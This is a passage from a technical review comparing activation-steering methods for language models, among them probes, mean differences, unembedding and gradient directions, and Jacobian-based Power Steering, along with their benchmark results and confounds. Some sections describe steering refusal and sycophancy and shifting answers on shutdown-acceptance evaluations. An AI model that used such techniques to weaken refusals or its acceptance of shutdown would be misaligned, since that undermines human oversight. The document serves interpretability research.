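Steering that barely changes unrelated predictions can still produce a hidden state unlike any the model normally has. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, use a measure of distance that makes paths through such states longer. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, averaged the layer-28 states for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. For days of the week, the curve is a loop. They then steered from one answer to another, either along the curve or in a straight line between the same endpoints.

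Along the curve, the most likely answer passed through the days in order. Along the straight line, probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the midpoint an unrelated token was sometimes likelier than any day. The researchers scored each path by how far its predictions were from those the model makes without steering. For weekdays, the straight line scored 0.93 and the curve 0.34. Averaged over weekdays, months, letters and ages, the straight line's predictions were 2.8 times as far off as the curve's.

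They also did the reverse, searching for hidden states that would make the predictions change in a natural order. The paths they found were much closer to the curve than straight lines were, although the match was weaker for ages than for the other three. A measure based on predictions, as in FishBack, may therefore favour similar paths to one based on natural hidden states, at least for concepts with a simple order.

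Following a curve takes more data than using a probe or a gradient, because someone has to collect hidden states for every value of the concept and know how the values are arranged. The curve also helps only at points between the start and the end. Both of Wurgaft and colleagues' paths end at the same hidden state, so a user who only wants to turn "Tuesday" into "Friday" gets the same result from the straight line.

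## Which steers better when gradients and probes are tested?

The result of a steering comparison depends on what the researchers hold equal. Sadeghi and Becker matched the disturbance to neutral text. The FishBack experiments compared gradients with the probe-based ITI at equal target probability, and the J-lens swaps used changes of equal length. Equal lengths favour directions that the model is more sensitive to, even when much of their effect is off-target. Tuning each method's strength separately is closest to practical use, but the result then depends on how the researchers score success.

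### Refusing questions about invented things

Galeone and colleagues measured the angle between a direction that detects a behaviour and one that changes it. Their main test was whether Gemma 2-2B-it refuses questions about things that don't exist, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" Their direction for steering towards refusal was the average row of the unembedding matrix $W_U$ for "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I", minus the average row for "The", "Yes", "is" and "It".

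They built a detection direction in two ways. The first was the mean difference between hidden states for invented and real entities. The second again used rows of $W_U$, averaging those for "I", "Unfortunately", "There", "It" and "This" and subtracting the average for "The", "In", "Paris", "Tokyo" and "1". Both directions separated invented from real entities almost perfectly. A trained probe did too, but the researchers never steered with its weights, so the experiment doesn't compare steering with a trained probe to steering with an unembedding direction.

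The row-based detection direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the refusal direction, an angle of about 83 degrees. For the mean difference, the cosine was −0.06. Unrelated directions with 2,304 entries typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in size, so 0.12 looks like a weak but real connection. However, the word lists alone could produce it. Both directions promote "I" and demote "The", while "It" has opposite signs in the two. If all the rows were equally long and perpendicular to each other, this overlap would give

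$$\cos = \frac{\tfrac{1}{20}+\tfrac{1}{20}-\tfrac{1}{20}}{\sqrt{10/25}\;\sqrt{8/16}} \approx 0.11.$$

Galeone and colleagues found cosines of 0.12 to 0.20 in four models from three families and took this consistency as evidence of a general regularity in language models. They used the same word lists each time, so at least part of the consistency probably comes from the lists. The cosine was almost identical before and after instruction tuning (0.1197 and 0.1200), which mainly shows that tuning barely changed the unembedding rows.

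The steering results are more informative than the angles, because two directions that detect about equally well had opposite effects when added. Adding the mean difference increased fabrication. Adding the row-based detection direction at layers 20 to 25, with a strength of 15, reduced fabrication from about 70% to 40% on 100 invented entities and caused no refusals on 50 real ones.

These results do not show that the refusal direction steers better than the row-based detection direction. The researchers compared the two at equal strength by rotating from one towards the other:

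$$d(\theta) = \cos\theta\; d_{\text{detect}} + \sin\theta\; d_{\text{refuse}\perp},$$

where $d_{\text{refuse}\perp}$ is the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to the detection direction. Without steering, the model refused 12 of 20 questions about invented entities. It refused 17 at 0 degrees (pure detection), 18 at 15 degrees and 16 at 90 degrees, which is only about 7 degrees from the refusal direction itself. With 20 questions, differences of one or two are within the noise.

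They then tested the 15-degree direction on 115 harder questions. Refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible inventions such as the "Treaty of Valmora", with one false refusal among 55 real questions. At a strength of 10, there were no false refusals, but the rates rose only to 57% and 33%. The test did not include either direction on its own, so the improvement may not come from the rotation.

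Galeone and colleagues suggest that the detection signal has little effect because the model tends to copy the name in the question. At layer 25, the logit lens gives "Nor", the start of "Norlandia", a probability of about 99%. The part of the hidden state perpendicular to the detection direction is about 12 times as large as the part along it. But this ratio is even higher for real entities, so it does not by itself explain why the model fabricates answers about invented ones.

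In smaller tests with 15 invented and 15 real entities per model, the rotated direction also worked in two other model families. It raised refusals in Qwen 2.5 1.5B from about 40% to 93%. Llama 3.2 1B already refused every invented entity, and pushing the opposite way made it fabricate answers for 80% of them. Neither push damaged the answers about real entities. Gemma 2 9B resisted steering, although its cosine of 0.13 was close to the smaller Gemma's. Galeone and colleagues conclude that the cosine can't predict whether a behaviour is steerable.

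Output format gave the opposite result. The unembedding row for an opening brace minus the row for the code-fence mark gave a direction that could be used both to detect whether Gemma was about to use a fence and to stop it from doing so. None of 100 random directions of the same length had any effect, nor did 10 unrelated row differences. Even in this case, a direction built from hidden states was nearly perpendicular to the row difference.

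The researchers therefore propose testing instead whether a steering direction can also detect the behaviour. The format direction had an AUROC of about 1, but the refusal direction had only about 0.7 for invented entities. Two behaviours are too few to establish the rule. Format is also an unusually easy case for an unembedding direction, because the model chooses the format in a single token.

### Steering towards a particular word

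Steering through the unembedding matrix also worked better for concrete words in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, an earlier comparison by Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024). They steered GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B towards ten topics, such as coffee, chess, yoga and San Francisco. They used 210 open-ended prompts and counted a run as a success if the topic's word or phrase appeared in the next 30 tokens.

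One study compared the logit lens and the tuned lens with probes, mean differences and sparse autoencoders, which learn a large set of directions from unlabelled hidden states. To make the comparison fair, it plotted success against the length of the change to the hidden state, as a fraction of the hidden state's own length.

The lenses normally only read hidden states, so the researchers had to add a way to edit them. For the logit lens, they multiplied the state by $W_U$, set one token's score to a multiple of the highest score, and mapped the scores back to a hidden state with a pseudoinverse. If the pseudoinverse keeps every dimension, the state changes along

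$$(W_U^\top W_U)^{-1} w_t.$$

This resembles the corrected direction $C^{-1}g$ of Park, Choe and Veitch rather than the plain gradient $w_t$, except that $C$ is computed after subtracting the average row. Bhalla and colleagues used a low-rank pseudoinverse, which also drops the weakest dimensions. Their result therefore supports using the unembedding matrix to choose a direction, but it doesn't show that the uncorrected row $w_t$ would have worked as well.

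At equal edit lengths, the logit lens and tuned lens steered successfully more often than the other methods, except in Gemma, where they did not beat ReFT-r1, a method that trains one direction for both detection and steering. The probes had reached 100% accuracy on training and test examples, yet needed much larger edits to steer. When the researchers limited the loss of coherence to one point on their rating scale, the logit lens succeeded about 50% of the time and the tuned lens about 60%. Asking the model to write about the topic gave a better combination of success and coherence than any of the edits.

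Bhalla and colleagues attribute the probes' weak steering to accidental correlations in the training sentences. The scoring probably contributed too, because a lens raises the score of the exact word the test looks for, while a probe could make the text more about coffee without making the model write "coffee". When the steering was too strong, only the lenses made the model repeat the topic word. In the paper's examples, the other methods produced loops of unrelated phrases.

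The sparse autoencoders' edits were nearly perpendicular to the lens edits, even when both succeeded, but somewhat similar in direction to the probe and mean-difference edits. The probe and mean-difference edits were also similar to each other, probably because they came from the same data. The researchers suggest that autoencoders, probes and mean differences tend to capture the text the model has already processed, while a lens captures more about the text it is about to produce.

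The lenses' advantage did not carry over reliably to broader concepts. For religious and gendered language, the researchers promoted ten tokens at once, such as "she", "her" and "herself". They couldn't use the logit lens to steer the models towards writing in French. No method was best across all three concepts and both models they tested.

### Probes, mean differences and prompting

*AxBench*, a benchmark for detection and steering, covers many more concepts. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) took 500 concepts from descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features and had a language model write 144 training examples for each. They used two models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, and tested every method at the same two layers in each model.

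For each concept, they steered the answers to ten ordinary instructions at 14 strengths. They chose the best strength on half the instructions and scored it on the other half. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a method that expresses the concept but ignores the instruction scores close to zero.

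| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering score (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Vector optimised on sample answers | 0.912 | 0.026 |

The probe and the mean difference detected concepts equally well, but the mean difference scored 2.4 times as high for steering. It steered better at all four layers, and its lead was larger at the earlier layer of each model. In Gemma 2 2B, the mean difference scored 0.297 at layer 10 and 0.178 at layer 20, while the probe scored between 0.09 and 0.10 at both. The sparse autoencoder was much worse than the probe at detection but better at steering, so good detection did not guarantee good steering.

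The benchmark doesn't rank output gradients for steering, because Wu and colleagues used their two gradient-based methods only for detection. Two of the steering vectors were trained with gradients through the language model, and they had the highest and lowest scores of all the steering vectors. The lowest-scoring one was trained only to make the sample answers more likely, and it may have overfitted because each concept had only 72 sample answers. The highest-scoring one, ReFT-r1, had a similar objective but also had to detect the concept, because during training the strength of its push depended on how strongly the text activated the direction. So access to the model's gradients is not enough to produce a good fixed vector.

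### Giving a probe information about the output

Shafran and Geva tried to improve probes by excluding directions that barely affect the predictions. Their "causal probe" starts from $G_h$, the sensitivity matrix they used to measure capacity. They average this matrix over the training examples and over predictions at the steered position and the next seven. The $r$ directions with the largest effect form the columns of a matrix $Q$. The probe then trains as usual, except that after each gradient step the weights become

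$$w \leftarrow QQ^\top w,$$

which removes everything outside the chosen directions.

The earlier example with $\Sigma = \mathrm{diag}(4,1)$ and $\Delta\mu = (2,1)$ shows the trade-off between steering and separating the classes. When the model responded only to the first entry, a step of length 1 along the discriminant raised that entry by just 0.45. Confining the probe to the first entry gives the direction $(1,0)$, and a step of the same length then raises that entry by 1. But the separation between the classes falls from 1.41 standard deviations to 1, because the probe can't use the less noisy second entry.

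In the main experiment, Shafran and Geva kept 128 directions out of several thousand. They steered the same four models towards the same 50 concepts as before, starting from 16 neutral openings. Each method used whichever of 14 strengths worked best on other openings. The score combined concept expression with fluency. Compared with ordinary probes, causal probes raised the median score by 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama. The gains were largest in early and middle layers. Median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

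This is good evidence that much of an ordinary probe's steering vector lies in directions that have little effect on the model's output. But restricting a probe to 128 dimensions also reduces overfitting, which could account for part of the gain. Causal probes often performed only about as well as mean differences, which take much less compute because they need no backward passes. The method also differs from output-gradient steering because its sensitivity matrix treats all tokens alike. The matrix measures which directions affect the predictions, and the labels determine which of those directions express the concept.

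In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) combined a probe with a gradient more directly. They used OpenVLA-OFT, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Its last hidden states pass through a small network, the action head, which outputs the next eight movements. The researchers wanted to steer physical quantities, such as the height of a mug or its distance from the robot's gripper. No output token stands for these quantities, so a logit can't serve as the target.

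Jeong and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict how a planned sequence of movements would change each quantity. Let $\phi(h)$ be a summary of the movements the action head produces from state $h$, and let $\lambda$ contain the probe's weights for the current situation. The predicted quantity is $\lambda\cdot\phi(h)$, and the steering direction is its gradient:

$$\left(\frac{\partial \phi}{\partial h}\right)^{\!\top}\lambda.$$

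This direction has the same form as $J^\top g$, with the probe's weights in place of the unembedding rows. They compared it with the probe direction without the action head, an ordinary probe for the quantity's current value, random directions, and a reference gradient from running the robot simulator. Every push had the same length.

For all seven quantities, the direction computed through the action head had a median cosine of 0.98 to 1.00 with the simulator's gradient, and it steered as well as that gradient did. Increasing the strength from −8 to 8 raised the white mug by 12.9 mm with either direction, but by only 2.1 mm with the probe direction without the head. Across the seven quantities, the direction without the head had 4% to 74% of the simulator gradient's effect. The ordinary probe moved four of the seven quantities the wrong way.

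The researchers also recomputed the direction each time the robot planned new movements. After 2.4 seconds, the gripper was 11.8 cm from the white mug without steering, 9 cm when steered towards it and 20 cm when steered in the opposite direction.

The probe contributed more here than in the language experiments because it supplied the only score to differentiate. The setting is also much easier than steering at a middle layer of a language model. Only one small network lies above the steered state, and both gradients pass through it, so they are more likely to agree closely. Collecting the probe's training data for a single task took nearly 13,000 simulated movement sequences.

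### When no direction improves the answers

Probes can often predict whether a model's reasoning will lead to a correct answer, but attempts to use this signal to improve reasoning have mostly failed. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, trained a model with only 3 million parameters to combine six numbers to reach a target, writing out each step and backtracking from dead ends. By the end of the written reasoning, linear probes predicted the answer's correctness with an AUROC of about 0.94.

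The researchers steered the model with probe directions, mean differences and vectors optimised by backpropagation to make a correct final answer more likely. They scaled the vectors to the same length, chose the layer, position and strength on separate problems, and compared steered and unsteered answers to 256 test problems. The unsteered model solves about 71% of problems, which left many wrong answers to correct. In the attention-head tests, no method corrected more than five. The mean difference corrected five wrong answers and spoiled four correct ones, while the optimised vector corrected five and spoiled three. Steering all 22 attention heads with the probe corrected three and spoiled seven. Steering more often mainly spoiled more answers.

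The optimised vector is the closest of the three to an output gradient, so its failure suggests that poor probes are not the only obstacle. The correct answer has different tokens in each problem, so one fixed vector has no consistent set of tokens to promote. Computing a new gradient for each problem would avoid this, but it requires knowing the answer, as in the experiment with contradictory sensor readings. Training also started from reasoning the model had already written, whereas in the test the model wrote new reasoning under steering.

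*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports a similar failure in a larger model, Ouro-RLTT, which has 2.6 billion parameters and runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. On logic questions, a probe that read the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated any answer, predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758. Part of this signal reflected the difficulty of the question, but when comparing a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, the probe gave the correct one a higher score 74% of the time.

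Kirin tried seven steering directions, mostly derived from older probes. Four were a probe's weights, those weights rescaled to match the hidden states, the mean difference, and the gradient of a probe's score, which isn't an output gradient. The other three came from small trained modules, one of which learned to raise the correct answer's logit.

None of the seven consistently improved the answers. One module, trained by reinforcement learning, earned more reward during training but did no better than a random direction of the same size on 12 new tasks. With samples this small, the experiments could easily have missed a modest benefit.

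Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, ran a much larger test on medical exam questions. Liu tried to correct "overthinking", where a model usually answers a question correctly but sometimes reasons its way to a wrong answer. Liu steered Llama 3.1 8B in 29 ways with fixed linear directions, including probe directions and mean differences, but accuracy on the 1,273 questions hardly changed. The same code did steer refusal, so a programming error is unlikely to explain the result.

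Weak detection may be part of the reason. The probe separated overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common class. The directions were also not specific to overthinking, since about 88% of the mean difference lay along a general direction from incorrect to correct answers. Steering along that shared direction lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points. None of the five families of methods used an output gradient.

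### The comparisons side by side

| Study | Model | Target | Directions compared | Result | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galeone and colleagues | Gemma 2-2B-it | Code fences | Row difference, random and unrelated directions | Only the row difference removed the fences | A single token decides the outcome |
| Galeone and colleagues | Gemma 2-2B-it | Refusing questions about invented entities | Two row-based directions, mean difference | Row-based directions about equal; mean difference backfired | Only 20 invented entities at equal strength; no trained probe |
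| Bhalla and colleagues | Four models, up to 8B | Ten words or phrases | Lenses, probe, mean difference, sparse autoencoder | Lenses generally best, but behind prompting | Success required the exact word that the lens promotes |
| Wu and colleagues (AxBench) | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 500 concepts | Probe, mean difference, trained vectors | Mean difference 0.239, probe 0.098, prompting 0.894 | No output-gradient steering |
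| Shafran and Geva | Four models, 7B to 9B | 50 concepts | Ordinary probe, causal probe, mean difference | Causal probe 17–118% better than ordinary probe, often level with mean difference | Fewer dimensions also reduce overfitting |
| Jeong and colleagues | OpenVLA-OFT | Seven physical quantities | Probe with and without the action head, simulator gradient | With the head, matched the simulator gradient | Only a small network above the steered state |
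| Nwadike and colleagues | 3M-parameter model | Correct arithmetic | Probe, mean difference, optimised vector | No consistent improvement | Correct tokens differ in every problem |
| Kirin | Ouro-RLTT, 2.6B | Correct reasoning | Seven, including the gradient of a probe's score | No consistent improvement | Very small samples |
| Liu | Llama 3.1 8B | Correct medical answers | 29 fixed linear configurations | Almost no change | Weak detection; no output gradient |

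## Does raising a token's score change the behaviour?

An output gradient targets chosen tokens, so successful steering may show only that those tokens became more likely. This matters most for multiple-choice tests, which steering research often uses as a proxy for behaviour. If the honest answer is always option C, a vector that promotes honesty and a vector that promotes the letter C get the same score.

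### Changing the labels under a fixed vector

*What Does Activation Steering Control?*, published in August 2026, separates raising a token's score from changing the behaviour by changing what the answer letters mean after the vector has been built. Its main dataset, NormBank, labels behaviours in context as taboo, normal or expected. Cooking on a boat, for example, is expected of the chef but taboo for the engineer. The prompts used A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. The researchers built each vector by averaging the differences between hidden states just before the answer in matched pairs of prompts, a method called contrastive activation addition (CAA). They then froze the vectors and tested them with the other five ways of assigning labels to letters.

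A vector built to move answers from taboo to expected favours C over A when C means expected and A means taboo. The labels can then be reassigned so that A means expected, B taboo and C normal. If the vector works through meaning, it should now raise A relative to B. If it works through letters, it should still raise C relative to A, which moves the model from "expected" to "normal".

The table shows the average effects for three pairs of labels in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each number is the change in a log-likelihood difference, minus the effect of random vectors of the same length.

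| Meaning of A, B, C | Old target letter over old source letter | Target label over source label |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

Most of this fits a simple model in which each vector has two parts. One part raises the old target letter and lowers the old source letter equally, and the other does the same for the labels' meanings. In the last three rows, which swap two letters, the parts don't interfere on average, so their sizes can be read directly as about 3.6 for letters and 0.9 for meaning. They add up to 4.5, close to the original 4.63. By this rough estimate, letters accounted for about four-fifths of the original effect.

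The researchers also replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with numbers, and shuffled the rows. The effect weakened, but it still followed the label's place in its sequence (C, Z or 3) more than the option's row on the page. In this larger test, Qwen followed meaning more than symbols, unlike the other three models.

The main experiment steered about three-quarters of the way up each model. When steering was applied halfway up instead, the effect of vectors of the same length depended more on the options' meaning than on their letters. Building the vector from states at the end of the scenario, before the options appeared, removed 98% of the letter effect, but these vectors hardly steered towards the right meaning either.

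### The part of the vector that moves the letters

To find out which part of the vector was responsible, the researchers used the gradients of the logit differences between the answer letters, taken at the last position before the answer. They used training prompts to find 4 to 16 directions per model that captured at least 90% of the gradients' squared length on new prompts. They then split each steering vector into a part within the subspace spanned by these directions and a perpendicular remainder.

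The part of the vector within the subspace had 15.4% of the squared length but kept 96.3% of the effect that followed the old letters. The remainder kept 1.0%, and scaling it up to the full vector's length made almost no difference.

For small pushes, nearly all of a vector's effect on the letters has to come from the part that lies along these gradients, so the 96.3% mainly confirms that the gradients from the training prompts still described the effect on new prompts. The 15.4% is more informative, because a random vector would have less than 0.5% of its squared length in so few dimensions. The mean difference had therefore picked up a lot of information about letters, although nobody had selected it for that. Removing the part along the gradients did not leave a vector that followed meaning better.

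The study also compared steering with the averaged gradient itself to steering with the mean difference, using vectors of equal length. The effect is measured as the change in the difference between two answers' probabilities.

| Direction | Effect on old letters | Lead of letters over meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference (CAA) | 0.215 | 0.236 |
| Averaged output gradient | 0.417 | 0.526 |
| Difference of unembedding rows | 0.152 | 0.212 |

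The averaged gradient moved the letters' scores almost twice as far as the mean difference did, and 2.7 times as far as the plain row difference. But it also favoured letters over meaning by the widest margin, as we would expect if the objection is right, since the target was a letter.

One remedy is to average the vectors built under all six assignments, so that each letter represents each label equally often. For the mean difference, this cut the effect under the original assignment from 4.62 to 1.26 but raised the effect on written-out labels from 2.85 to 3.91. Steering switched from following the symbols to following meaning in Llama and Gemma, but still followed the symbols slightly more in Mistral. Averaging gradients in the same way should cancel any component tied to a fixed letter, but the researchers tried this only with the mean difference.

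### Labelled directions can fail in the same way

A probe-based method adapted from ITI showed the same fault on NormBank. It used probes to select attention heads, then added the difference between the class means at those heads. In the three models where this worked at all, the old letters gained 6.3 to 7.3 under the new assignments, while the effect on the right label ranged from −3.1 to 1.7. In Llama, the best head's probe was 78.5% accurate, yet steering did not raise the target answer even under the original assignment.

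The fault does not appear in every model or dataset. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, mean differences followed letters in three models and meaning in Qwen. On Social Chemistry 101, which asks whether actions are bad, OK or good, they followed meaning on average under every new assignment. But the researchers steered three of the four models at earlier layers on that dataset, and earlier layers also favoured meaning on NormBank, so the difference may come from the layer as much as from the task.

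Even a balanced multiple-choice test may not predict what a model writes. The same study used published CAA vectors for Llama 2 7B and 13B to compare multiple-choice scores with free-form answers, which three language models graded from 0 to 10. The refusal vector strongly shifted the multiple-choice scores towards refusal but did not increase refusal in the written answers (−0.13 points). The sycophancy vector slightly lowered the multiple-choice score but made the written answers more sycophantic (+1.11). Only the hallucination vector raised both scores. None of these vectors came from an output gradient, so the disagreement is a problem for steering evaluations in general.

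Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, found another way labels can mislead. They averaged the differences between hidden states for correct and wrong answers, then added the resulting vector to Gemma 3 4B. The vector pushed the model towards whichever answer it already preferred, whether correct or wrong.

Their probes showed a similar dependence. In Qwen2.5 7B, they trained a probe only to tell which of two wrong answers the model rated more likely. The probe then picked the correct answer to 78% of science questions, compared with 50% when they ranked answers by average log-probability. A probe for correctness may therefore largely detect which answer the model rates more likely. An output gradient for a named answer avoids this failure, because a small push along it always raises that answer's score, but using it requires knowing which answer to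 name.

### What does a hidden-state push add to a logit edit?

Pushing the final normalised state adds a fixed bias to the logits, so editing the logits directly would have the same effect. A direct edit is also more flexible, because it can set each token's bias separately and change it with the context.

*Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWAI, a method that steers a model's style by raising the logits of selected tokens. SWAI scores each token by comparing how often it appears in texts with the desired style and in other texts, with a discount for rare words. At each step of generation, it takes the model's 100 most likely tokens and adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 with the highest scores. This makes each of those 50 about 4.5 times as likely relative to the tokens left unchanged.

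With Llama 3.1 8B, the text matched the intended reading level 84.5% of the time, compared with 37.1% for prompting. For politeness, the figures were 77.2% and 56.7%. GPT-4o graded the texts, and human annotators recognised the intended reading level in 63% to 78% of them, depending on the level. The choice of tokens mattered, since using another level's scores cut accuracy on elementary texts from 91.7% to 9.5%.

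The comparison with prompting favours SWAI because the researchers used base models that had not been trained to follow instructions. They also did not compare SWAI with any method that changes hidden states. Still, the results show that word choice alone can control some aspects of style. An and colleagues call the method training-free, but it needs labelled texts, as a probe does.

Raising one token's score can also change the rest of a response, because the model generates each new token based on the earlier ones. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* used reinforcement learning to train a steering vector for the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The vector closed more than half the gap in maths accuracy between the base model and a fully trained one, mostly by making "To" more likely as the first word. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without the vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 percentage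 points, about 75% of the vector's gain.

A logit edit can affect later text only by changing which token the model outputs. If the model would have output the same token anyway, the edit has no effect on what follows. Changing the activations at an earlier layer can still affect later words through attention, and the layers above can turn that change into different words depending on the context.

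The vector trained for the second-to-last layer of the same Qwen model gives some evidence of this extra processing. It raised accuracy more than the last-layer vector did. Adding it after the final layer instead, so that no layer processed it, reduced the gain to about the last-layer vector's level. Most of the extra gain came through the final layer's feed-forward step, so even one more layer can help. But this vector also came from reinforcement learning, and a next-token gradient might not find it, because such a gradient takes the layers above into account only as far as they affect the next token.

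### Choosing a target for honesty or style

For a behaviour such as refusal, even the first word is an ambiguous target. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) used "I" as the target token for refusal, as in "I can't help with that", but "I" can also begin "I'd be happy to help". First-token scores can also miss improvements in the generated text. In their main experiment, they computed the second derivatives of the target token's loss and removed the part of a CAA vector that lay along the 15 most sharply curved directions. This part made up 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length. Removing it barely changed the first-token scores, but the cleaned vector did better in all 25 tests on generated text, which covered three tasks and three models.

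A set of tokens is less ambiguous than a single token, but the score has to combine them. Averaging their logits gives each token's unembedding row equal weight. Taking the logarithm of their total probability, as Plug and Play Language Models did, gives more weight to tokens that are already likely. If "No" has a probability of 0.09 and "cannot" has 0.01, this second score gives the row for "No" nine times the weight of the row for "cannot". The second score is better for steering towards any natural way to express the concept, while the average pushes harder for words that may not fit the context.

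For style, a table like SWAI's could supply the weights. If $r$ holds a score for each token, the target is $r\cdot z$ and, leaving aside the final normalisation, its gradient at an earlier layer is

$$\nabla_{h_\ell}(r\cdot z) = J^\top W_U^\top r.$$

This would replace a researcher's guess about the right words with statistics from labelled texts. An and colleagues used their scores only to edit logits, so their results don't show whether this gradient would steer well.

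No fixed set of tokens works for honesty, because the honest answer changes with the question. One alternative is to score a whole response $y$ instead of its first token:

$$\log P(y\mid x) = \sum_k \log P(y_k \mid x, y_{<k}).$$

The gradient of this sum takes one backward pass to compute and includes a push's effect on every later token in the response. It also works for names and phrases of several tokens, for which the J-lens has no vector. Subramani and colleagues optimised their sentence vectors for this sum, and *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) steers sentiment with the average of such vectors for positive Yelp sentences minus the average for negative ones. However, the target is now a specific wording. Covering the many ways to be honest takes many example responses, so the gradient loses its main advantage over a probe.

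Reinforcement learning avoids having to choose the wording. The model writes several responses, a grader gives each a reward $R(y)$, and the gradient with respect to the steering vector $v$ is

$$\nabla_v\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\left[(R(y)-b)\,\nabla_v \log P(y\mid x)\right],$$

where $b$ is the average reward for that prompt. Responses that score above average pull the vector towards themselves, and those below average push it away. If every response gets the same reward, the gradient is zero. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* used this formula with a reward for correct maths answers, but any behaviour that someone can grade would do. It is expensive, since each step used 16 responses to each of 128 prompts, or 2,048 in total. The vector is also only as good as the grader.

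The mean difference remains the simpler option when examples are easy to collect, but how well it steers depends on where the hidden states come from. *Where Steering Signals Come From* found that states from the end of the prompt, just before the model shows the behaviour, steered best on average, while states from answers that already showed the behaviour were among the worst. But the NormBank vectors picked up the answer letters at the end of the prompt, so the best position for steering may also be the easiest to contaminate with format. The study's "tail subtraction" removes the state that the end of the prompt produces by itself, which may reduce this contamination.

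### Steering without a target token

Power Steering, a method from 2026, does without a target altogether. It takes the Jacobian $J_{\ell\to m}$ from one layer to a later one and looks for the unit vectors that the layers in between amplify most:

$$v_1 = \arg\max_{\lVert v\rVert = 1} \lVert J_{\ell\to m}\,v\rVert.$$

These are the Jacobian's top right singular vectors. *an exploration of the j lens* describes using the same calculation to find the direction with the largest overall effect on the logits.

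Power iteration finds these vectors without computing the full matrix. It starts with a random vector, multiplies it repeatedly by $J^\top J$ and rescales it each time. In the earlier example with

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1\\ 2 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J^\top J = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix},$$

each step makes the first entry four times larger relative to the second. After five steps, a vector that started at $(1,1)$ points almost exactly along $(1,0)$, which $J$ doubles in length. The vector $(-1,0)$ would do equally well, because the method measures only the size of the effect. Someone still has to find out what each direction does and which sign to use.

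Ayyub and Strand's *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* compared Power Steering with CAA on Qwen3-14B, using seven of Anthropic's tests for advanced-AI risks. Finding several Power Steering vectors for one pair of layers took about as much compute as 15 forward passes. Power Steering steered more strongly than CAA and transferred better between tests, both in first-token logit differences and in generated text graded by a language model. So did MELBO, which needs more compute and optimises a vector to cause the largest change at a later layer. MELBO was modestly better than Power Steering on generated text.

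An earlier post, *Power Steering*, describes a smaller comparison in which the target was not used to compute the vectors but was used to choose among them. The comparison used questions about accepting shutdown and modification by humans, with the answer letters balanced. Power Steering produced 12 candidate vectors, and the experimenter chose one by its effect on the logit difference between the two answers to the evaluation questions. CAA had only one vector, so part of Power Steering's advantage may come from picking the best of 12. With CAA, the model always gave a clear answer at every strength, while with the other methods unclear answers became much more common at high strengths.

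The post's arithmetic experiment is better evidence that a Jacobian can reveal a behaviour that no single token represents. Qwen3-1.7B-Base usually guessed the answers to problems such as "a=5+6, b=2+7, what is a*b?" and got about 6% right. The best vector, from a search over 378 pairs of layers, made the model work through the steps and raised accuracy to 90%. On similar new problems, accuracy rose from 7.5% to 80%, but on harder word problems it fell from 79% to 68%. On creative writing and coding prompts, the method mostly changed tone and formatting.

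Azizi and colleagues found that steering with only the sharply curved part of a CAA vector worked against the intended token on 53% to 100% of inputs in all 36 conditions. They argue that the later layers amplify these directions for reasons unrelated to the concept, so the effect varies erratically between inputs. Power Steering also looks for strongly amplified directions, but it measures their effect on a later hidden state instead of the curvature of a token's loss. A vector that works on the prompt used to find it therefore needs testing on many other prompts, in generated text as well as in token scores.
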